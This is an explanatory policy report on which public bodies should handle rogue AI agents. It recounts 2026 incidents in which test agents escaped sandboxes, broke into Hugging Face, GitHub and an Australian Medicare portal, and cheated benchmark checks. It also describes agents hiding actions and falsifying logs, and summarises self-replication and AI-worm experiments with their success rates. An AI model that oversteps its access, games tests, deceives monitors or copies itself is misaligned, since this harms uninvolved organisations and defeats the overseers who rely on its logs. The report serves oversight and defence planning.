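# Rogue AI Agents as a Job for Cybersecurity Agencies

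## What are rogue AI agents, and what do cybersecurity agencies do?

A rogue AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that acts on computers in ways that neither its developer nor the person running it authorised. The Indian news magazine The Week (2026) reported that in July 2026 an unreleased model from the American company OpenAI got out of the isolated environment where testers were trying its skills at cybersecurity tasks. Governments need to decide which public body should deal with such events. National cybersecurity agencies are the natural candidates, since they already help victims of hostile software and know many of the companies whose machines it reaches. The main ones discussed here are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom. Their governments probably did not have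 rogue AI agents in mind when they founded them.

### Agents, operators and model weights

A chatbot answers a question, and nothing further happens until a person acts on the answer. An AI agent connects the same kind of model to tools so that it can work on a task by taking many steps on computers. CISA, the NCSC and three other agencies helped the Australian Cyber Security Centre write a guide to these systems, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The guide lists an agent's parts as a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), external tools, outside data sources, memory and a means of planning.

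These parts work in a loop. Ordinary software sends the model a description of the task and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete or something interrupts it. Some agents also start other agents and give them parts of the work. A person may type only a goal, such as the guide's example "minimise downtime for this server", and the model then chooses the steps. Partly for this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

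An AI agent's developer is the company that trained the model, and its operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task. If a hospital uses an OpenAI model to manage its appointments, the hospital is the operator and OpenAI is the developer. A laboratory testing its own model is both. The distinction matters in an emergency because each party can intervene in different ways. The operator can stop the software around the model and cancel the agent's passwords. The developer can refuse to run the model, but only if it runs on the developer's machines.

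Whether it does depends on who holds the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can keep running the model without permission. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor requests and turn customers away. Others publish the weights and cannot take them back once people have downloaded them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) that people can obtain and modify open models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect. They also want governments to do more to protect the weights that developers keep private.

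The weights matter just as much if the agent itself does the copying. The software around a model is usually small and easy to copy, but a copy without the weights must rely on the developer's servers, or on another model it can reach over the internet, for every decision. Without that connection, it can do very little. A copy that includes the weights doesn't need the connection.

### Four situations that the word "rogue" blurs

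People use the term "rogue agent" loosely. The Week uses it for an agent that has escaped its limits through a bug or a gap in its safety training, which can happen without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors use it for an agent that an attacker has compromised and that then spreads harm to the agents working alongside it. A sounder way to sort the cases is by who, if anyone, wanted the harmful act.

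Sometimes an agent causes harm because its operator told it to, as when a criminal has an agent break into a company's network. This is misuse. The agent is not rogue, because its operator authorised the break-in, although the developer's terms of use almost certainly forbade it. The police can look for the person who gave the instruction.

Sometimes an agent misbehaves because an outsider has hijacked it. Attackers can do this to an honest operator's agent by planting instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox, reads a phishing email and downloads malicious software, following instructions in the email. In another of their examples, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes control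 of a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The firm is slow to notice because the activity in the logs looks like a trusted agent's normal work.

An agent can also overstep without anyone wanting it to, by pursuing its task in ways nobody allowed. The same agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which the agent meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. More alarmingly, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, found in tests that some agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to a summary by the accountancy body ICAEW (2026).

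The last situation is an agent running with no operator. The person who started it may have lost access to it or lost interest, or the agent may have copied itself to a machine where nobody asked for it. No one is setting its task or able to cancel its passwords. Somani and colleagues use a wider term, loss of control, for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. The term could cover a severe enough case of overstepping as well as an agent with no operator.

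Agents that are hijacked, overstep their authority or have no operator all count as rogue, because neither developer nor operator authorised what they do. The line between misuse and rogue behaviour is not always clear. If somebody launches an agent with orders to keep itself going and then walks away, that is plainly misuse on the first day. A year later, when nobody can call it back, it is hard to say how it differs from an agent that got loose by accident. People responding to an incident usually won't know at the outset which situation they are in, because the strange activity they see on a machine may look much the same whether or not a human is directing it.

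### Where a rogue agent runs

However an agent became rogue, it needs physical machines to run on, and whoever controls those machines has the best chance of stopping it. There are three cases.

In the developer-hosted case, such as the OpenAI model of July 2026, the model runs on its developer's own servers. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that looks like the real internet, with what The Week describes as fake companies, fake servers, fake bank accounts and inboxes. An agent has escaped when its actions reach systems outside the sandbox. Its weights may still be on the developer's servers, in which case the company can shut the model down as soon as it notices.

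A rogue agent may run on rented servers. For example, an agent with access to a firm's account at a cloud provider, a company that sells computing time, could rent another machine, load a model whose weights anyone may download, and start a second agent there. The provider has the customer's name and payment records and physically controls the machine, so it can shut down the second agent quickly once somebody alerts it. Until then it has little reason to investigate, because the account appears to belong to an ordinary paying customer.

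The hardest case is an agent running on hijacked servers. Suppose an agent breaks into poorly maintained servers at a dental practice in Leeds and a haulage firm in Ohio, and installs itself on both. Neither business is likely to know. No single company can switch off both servers, and they are in different jurisdictions.

An agent can move from one hosting case to another. Its case depends on where the model runs, even if it does damage elsewhere. For example, a model on its developer's servers could break into the haulage firm's computers without installing itself there.

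### The vocabulary of malware

Most of what cybersecurity agencies know about stopping software on other people's machines comes from dealing with malware, which is software written to damage computers or use them without their owners' consent. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next across a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A botnet is a collection of infected machines, sometimes many thousands, that one person or group controls remotely. The controller usually directs them through a command server, which sends orders and collects whatever the machines return. Police and security companies try to disable botnets that depend on a command server through a takedown, a coordinated operation to seize the server or divert its traffic. The infected machines then stop receiving orders, but the malware remains on them.

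Cybersecurity agencies regard AI as part of their field. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors, including CISA and the NCSC, describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" that organisations should protect under their existing security frameworks. This advice is about organisations' own agents and does not cover who should act when somebody else's agent arrives. Somani and colleagues are more cautious about existing tools, and regard firewalls and malware detection as essential against a loss of control but possibly insufficient.

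### CISA and the NCSC

CISA is the American government's lead civilian cybersecurity agency and part of the Department of Homeland Security. It became an agency on 16 November 2018, when the President signed a law upgrading an existing directorate of the department, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (2018). It serves federal agencies, state and local governments, and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water utilities. It mostly offers them help, including technical assistance, tools, exercises and training, according to a CISA factsheet. In an incident, CISA leads the "asset response", which means helping victims secure their systems, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads the "threat response", which means pursuing whoever is responsible. Nearly 1,000 CISA employees, close to a third of the workforce, have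 left since President Trump returned to office, though the agency planned to hire about 300, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026, and in early November the White House still had no nominee for the permanent post, as Starks (2026) reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

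The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It opened in October 2016 and brought together parts of GCHQ and of MI5, the domestic security service. The NCSC serves private individuals as well as businesses and public bodies, and its work too is largely guidance, tools and help after an attack. In the year to August 2025 it received 1,727 reports of possible incidents, of which 429 needed its support and 204 were "nationally significant", up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). Much of this concerns foreign governments. Richard Horne, the chief executive, said in a lecture that more than 200 incidents had affected critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and that he believed states were involved in about three quarters of them, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the defence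 think tank RUSI. The NCSC's plans for AI also focus on attackers. They include a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and an initial £60 million for Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

### What a lead agency has to do

The lead agency for a problem is the public body that must answer for it. When the problem is a rogue agent, the lead agency has five duties: to detect the agent, receive reports about it, decide what to do, stop it and answer for the result.

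Detection means noticing a rogue agent without waiting for a victim to complain. At present this falls mostly to developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Somani and colleagues observe that independent evaluators check little of that work, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

Receiving reports is a separate duty because much of the evidence will always be in private hands. A developer may see its own model misbehave, or a cloud provider may notice a customer behaving oddly. Both need to know whom to contact and need a reason to do so, which is why Somani and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting. Companies can be unsure whom to tell even about ordinary hacking. One industry source told Axios that cuts and uncertainty at CISA had made it harder for them to know where to send threat intelligence.

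Somebody must then decide whether the event is an emergency and how much disruption to accept to end it. Switching off a rented server causes little disruption if only the agent is using it, but much more if a hospital is using it too. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in the industry's safety frameworks for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, so the agency would have little guidance.

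Stopping the agent takes either legal power or willing partners, and the partners depend on where it is hosted. A developer can shut down its own model, and a cloud provider can close an account. Hijacked machines require something like a takedown or a visit to each owner in turn. Delay makes all of these harder. The RAND researchers warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

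Answering for the result means explaining afterwards what happened, who was at fault and why the response was quick or slow. With AI agents, even the facts may be hard to establish. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a wrong payment that results from a chain of decisions by several agents, where the logs are so fragmented that the organisation cannot tell which component made the mistake. A government would face the same difficulty with less access to the logs. An agency can give advice, pass on warnings and help with repairs without carrying this duty. The lead agency is the one whose head ministers or a congressional committee can summon to explain why the AI agent is still running.

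## What happened when AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, it emerged that agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and one run by the British government's AI Security Institute, had escaped the environments meant to contain them during tests. Most of them then broke into computers belonging to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, without being told to. There is no sign that an attacker had hijacked any of them, and all of them still had an operator, although the operator was usually not watching.

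### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to find a weakness in a program, exploit it and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop its commercial models from carrying out such attacks, according to its technical report of 26 August. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

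Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with more safeguards. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. The prototype was responsible for most of what followed.

OpenAI had two months of warnings. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, and left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents began using the server the same way, and it became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, and some in an unrelated run were already using Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed. A team inside OpenAI saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and noticed the message board.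 The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents were so active on the server that it went down, and on 5 July investigators discovered that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. The investigation's leaders did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened access to it and told the supplier about one of the flaws. It restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

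The agents were back on the internet the next day. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their exercises. On 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from access to one server to administrator access over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

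Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. The agents divided up the work but also got in one another's way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes fragments of their written reasoning. One agent noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another then posted GO on the message board and set a deadline of six minutes.

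Much of this persistence was due to the exercises. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating. But some had read online that ExploitGym also checks whether an agent found the flag by the intended method, and in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to try to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

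Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It saw tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its security staff used their own AI agents to help stop the intrusion on their side. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

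On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity prompted OpenAI's staff to look at its research network again. By then, agents had gained administrator control of a cluster of machines there. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

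OpenAI took days to shut down all the models, even though they ran on its own machines. It ended the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert, and by 23 July it had reported that the prototype's whole family of models was shut down. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed.

The agents had left a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched orders and sent back results, much as botnet malware does. The models giving the orders were still running at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them to store data or relay traffic. The company's account of the intrusion does not show any agent copying model weights to an outside machine, so this was a sandbox escape by developer-hosted agents, not autonomous replication.

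### Anthropic, the AI Security Institute, Google and Meta

In the week of the disclosure, OpenAI also described a different model that had looked for ways to act outside its sandbox during an internal test. The test was based on a public contest in training a small language model. OpenAI wrote that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying.

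Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed failures in its own tests soon afterwards. Then the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that one of its agents had breached GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the NCSC, compared these cases with OpenAI's in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*. He is unimpressed by the testers' precautions but not much alarmed by the results.

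AISI was testing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it ran the test itself and took responsibility for what the agent did. Like the others, it did not fully monitor the agent in real time. The agent tried to conceal some of its actions. The test took place in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, so AISI had been warned, and Martin suspects it mainly regrets not changing its methods immediately. It has since promised to monitor every such test live and have a way to stop the agent. Martin wants everyone who does this work to do the same, and at the time he found neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as explicit.

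OpenAI has also had trouble with cybersecurity tests that other organisations ran on its models. In a statement, it attributed the trouble to a misconfigured environment that let the models reach the public internet. OpenAI had not set up the environment and could not have checked it as easily as the tester could.

Google's cases were the last to become public, when The Wall Street Journal reported them on 18 September. Its Gemini system had escaped from testing and broken into three other companies' systems on separate occasions earlier in the year. Eric Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, attributed these incidents to the same defects in testing environments that had already affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

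### The Medicare portal and the email nobody read

A much smaller intrusion did the most to make this a matter for governments. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and publishes statistics about it through a web portal. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Accounts that date the breach to 18 June are probably using American time.

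The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but its task was only to look something up, which had nothing to do with hacking.

There is no sign that Services Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found out only because it went back over billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, but OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company says it meant to give the agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

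According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address for members of the public to report security problems. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The company offered to brief the agency's security staff.

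This is roughly how an outside researcher would report a bug. But a researcher has usually found a weakness, whereas OpenAI was telling a government that its own software had already exploited one. An inbox for tip-offs is a poor place for that message because the staff who read it have no particular reason to treat one email as more urgent than the rest.

Services Australia checked the inbox once a day. Its staff saw the email on the afternoon of Friday, 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September. That day the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for national cybersecurity. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI safety institute nine days after the email. Services Australia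 did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Earlier that month Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the matter.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. He said that it happened on 18 June and that OpenAI alerted the government 84 days later, on 10 September, through a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). David Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) added that three other government systems might have been compromised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government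 website. OpenAI apologised, promised money for Australian cyber defences and began creating a local response task force. Its representatives later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI reported the next case within a few days of discovering it, compared with four weeks the previous time. On 29 September its reviewers found that agents had also got into a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI spent 48 hours checking, then told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, and the case was public by 2 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), again relaying the Guardian, this was the sixth Australian government site whose managers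 had heard from the company since the start of September. OpenAI was no faster at discovering break-ins, since it still took about three months to find the one in June.

### What the escapes had in common

The Hugging Face and Medicare cases are far better documented than the others, as the gaps in the table show.

| Case | Task set | What the agent did | How long its operator was unaware | Who noticed, and who stopped it | Who was told, and when | Damage |
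|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hacking exercises (ExploitGym) | Ran commands on 41 servers; copied private code and data | 9 days from the break-in of 11 July | Hugging Face noticed and stopped it on its own systems; OpenAI shut down the models | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | Private code, data and credentials taken; clean-up at both companies |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | Broke into outside systems | No live monitoring | — | The public, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure | No wider harm known |
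| AISI and GitHub | Cybersecurity test of Anthropic and OpenAI tools | Breached GitHub; tried to conceal some actions | No live monitoring | — | The public, within weeks of the test | No wider harm known |
| Meta | — | Escaped through similar defects in testing | — | — | — | — |
| Google | Tests of Gemini | Broke into three companies on separate occasions | — | — | The public on 18 September, through the press | — |
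| OpenAI and Services Australia | Research into medical spending | Took non-public data; read program files | 55 days | OpenAI, in a later review; nobody intervened at the time | Services Australia by email on 10 September | No sign of access to patient records |
| OpenAI and New South Wales | — | Reached non-public historical bushfire data | About 3 months | OpenAI, in a later review; nobody intervened at the time | The state and the Australian Signals Directorate, by 2 October | — |

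In the three cases Martin examined, the testers had deliberately removed the normal safety features to find out the most the models could do. Nobody was watching the agents in real time, and Martin doubts that an observer could have stopped them. He considers this surprisingly easy to fix. He and the NCSC's chief technical officer both think testers should monitor every test and be able to end it.

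What happened inside OpenAI suggests that it will be harder than that. The company's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who looked into it let the test continue. A monitor is of little use if the person on call thinks that strange behaviour is normal for a hacking test, which is an easy mistake to make. METR (2026) also found that agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and had done so in places in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. This was all on a small scale, but it shows that agents can falsify the logs people would use to supervise them.

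According to the accounts, the developers hosted all of these agents. Nobody has shown that any of them rented a server to run itself on or installed a copy of itself on a hijacked one, and none of the cases counts as replication. AISI's case differs slightly because a government body operated the agents, while the models came from private companies and probably ran on those companies' servers. In principle, a cybersecurity agency could have stopped any of these agents by calling the developer and having it shut down.

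The organisations that were attacked did not know which developer to contact. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but the attack was not linked to OpenAI until 20 July, and that happened because OpenAI was doing its own investigation. Services Australia did not know it had been attacked. In both cases, the missing information was in the developer's own records.

### How much harm was done?

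Martin says the harm was "negligible; arguably it is zero". He argues that an intrusion may be illegal and unsettling but does no damage in itself, and that nobody suffered from these. He adds that the conditions were highly artificial and unlikely to recur outside a laboratory for now. Meanwhile, Iran appeared to have got into the water supply in Minnesota and possibly in seven other states. That attack had nothing to do with AI and received far less attention in Britain. Martin worries that rogue agents will distract officials from such dangers. He is also unsure whether "rogue" is the right word for software trying to finish the task its operator gave it.

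When he wrote, only the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases were public. The later disclosures don't contradict his main claim, since nobody has shown that the Australian breaches exposed a patient's records or put anyone in danger. They do weaken his point about artificial conditions, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research for somebody, as many commercial agents do every day, though it lacked their safeguards. OpenAI, which called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

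The incidents were also disruptive and expensive. OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised cluster and delay training its most advanced models, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review its agents' past activity. As the company responsible, OpenAI bore most of the burden, but Hugging Face and Services Australia, which had done nothing to cause the incidents, also had to investigate and repair their systems.

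The agents that attacked Hugging Face had credentials for its cloud accounts, internal messaging and source code, and could have done a great deal of harm. The damage was small because they used most of that access to look for the answers to a test. At one point they altered a private repository and proposed a change to the code, but the change never reached the company's live systems. An agent with a different task might have used the same access differently.

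The break-ins also risked causing misunderstandings between countries. Martin thinks the security expert Bruce Schneier had a point when he wondered what sort of international crisis would have followed if a Chinese model had broken into Hugging Face. A government that finds an unexplained intrusion in its health portal may well suspect a foreign state first, and until September Australia could not have known that no foreign state was responsible.

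The main objection to Martin's estimate is that it covers only the escapes that people have found, and nobody knows how many they have missed. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were noisy and it had a capable security team. The Medicare agent was quiet, and its victim did not notice it. OpenAI probably looked for it only because the Hugging Face attack forced a review. On 28 July the company wrote that it had so far found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. Two weeks later it had found the Medicare breach, which was much less severe, and by October it had told six Australian government bodies about sites that its agents had reached. Developers that have not carried out such a review may not know what their agents have done.

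The number of undiscovered escapes is unknown but not necessarily large. The worst escapes are probably the most likely to be discovered, because victims will investigate when their systems stop working, so those still hidden may be mostly trivial. This reasoning is weaker for theft, which can leave systems working normally. OpenAI alone had 50 petabytes of records to review, and it was still reviewing them in early October.

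## Can an AI agent copy itself and keep itself running?

No agent that escaped its test in 2026 is known to have copied itself. Agents have copied themselves many times in laboratories, but the researchers had nearly always told them to, and had given them machines that were easy to break into. The experiments therefore show that agents can copy themselves, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could keep itself running on the open internet.

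Autonomous replication takes up to five steps. The agent must get model weights, obtain a computer that can run them, install a working copy, pay for the computer, and avoid removal. An agent on hijacked machines can skip the payment, because the machines' owners pay the bills. An agent on rented machines does not have to break into anything, but it needs an income and perhaps a false identity. In 2024, METR used the name "rogue replication" for the danger of agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This was mostly a forecast at the time.

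### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute, tests the steps of self-replication separately. The researchers worked backwards from a completed replication to the abilities it requires: obtaining weights, installing copies on new machines, obtaining computers and money, and persistence, which means keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control. They then wrote 20 families of tasks. In one, a model has to open an account with Amazon's cloud service. In another, it has to produce a selfie and a matching identity card that fool a simple version of the "know your customer" check that banks use. The hardest to pass by luck is probably the one in which a model must copy itself to another machine so that the copy can do the same. Everything ran in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

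The institute tested seven leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest version of each task. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They all failed the identity check, and they struggled to steal weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running.

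The 50% threshold applies to the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52, if the attempts are independent). Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for opening a cloud account, where a failed sign-up has almost no consequences, but it is a poor guide to stealing weights from a company whose security staff may notice the first attempt. But some failures may have hidden real ability, since models sometimes reported finishing a task they had not started, or noticed that the environment was a simulation and refused to continue.

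A model that cannot do RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate itself, but a model that can do all of them may still fail to combine them. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave newer scores for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were still much better at obtaining computers and money than at installing copies and keeping them running, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

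### Getting the weights

An agent can easily get a copy of its model if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran more than 1,000 experiments at the research group Palisade for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In some of them, without anyone suggesting it, the agent worked out that its model was publicly available and downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face.

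To copy itself, an agent that runs on a private model has to take the model file from its developer. Since the Hugging Face incident, developers have made that harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company now encrypts the saved versions of its most capable models, restricts access to them and monitors all their tool use. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage, so the encryption and access controls matter.

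A private model may not need its own weights to keep an agent running, however. Air and colleagues had Anthropic's and OpenAI's models install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model, along with the software and instructions an agent needs. The result is a less capable successor rather than a copy, but it would still have the instructions. The difference matters little to whoever has to shut it down, because the developer could not switch it off.

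### Obtaining computers and installing a copy

In the Palisade experiments, an agent had to break into a web server, take control of it and leave behind a model that answered requests. The table gives the results for the first machine in the chain. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part.

| Model | Weights it had to install | Runs refused | Working copy, when it did not refuse |
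|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 4% | 0% |
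| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 33% |

The Claude models rarely failed because they couldn't break in. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run they did not refuse, but then mostly failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 was hardly better at breaking in, but it got the copy working in 29 of 36 runs. Installation was one of the steps models did poorly on in RepliBench, and at least on simple machines it stopped being a serious obstacle within a few months.

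The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment. This was a single demonstration, and copying succeeded less often in the larger set of trials. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of attempts on the second machine and 6% on the third, again excluding refusals.

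The researchers had made the targets easy. Each server had one simple weakness, had no defences such as intrusion detection, and stored the login details the agent needed where it would find them. The agent also knew which server to attack. On the real internet, it would have to find one with enough graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. Few publicly reachable servers have them, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable ones is probably the main obstacle.

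Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, found a way round the shortage of machines that can run a model. Their worm, built for research at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, installs an open-weight model only on machines with a suitable GPU. Copies on weaker machines send their prompts to the stronger ones. The team released the worm 15 times on a closed network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses, and let it run without intervention for seven days each time. On average it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. In three cases it used published warnings to exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Copies on weaker machines stop working if they lose contact with every machine that has the model, but the worm had the model on several machines and didn't use any company's servers.

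AI agents may eventually be able to run on small devices without GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested this at Anthropic. They ran Google's Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it worked, though slowly. (Parameters are the numbers in the weights file, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) In a separate test, described by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, they put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate from past progress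 that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. Its own software launched the agents, its instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right that this does not demonstrate a worm on household televisions. The missing password matters less because the Palisade and Toronto agents did have to break in. Still, nobody has shown agents breaking into a varied network and running on modest hardware. The Toronto worm did the first but relied on machines with GPUs, and Anthropic's test used modest machines that required no password.

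The strongest current models are probably better at breaking into systems than any model in the table. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic makes a more modest claim about Claude Opus 5.5, which matches or beats the company's earlier models on every cybersecurity test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but the company sees no sign that it can develop new kinds of attack. Neither finding measures replication. Air and colleagues point out that both companies used to treat replication as a capability that could require stronger safeguards before release, and that neither does now. The timing is odd, because replication scores rose quickly afterwards.

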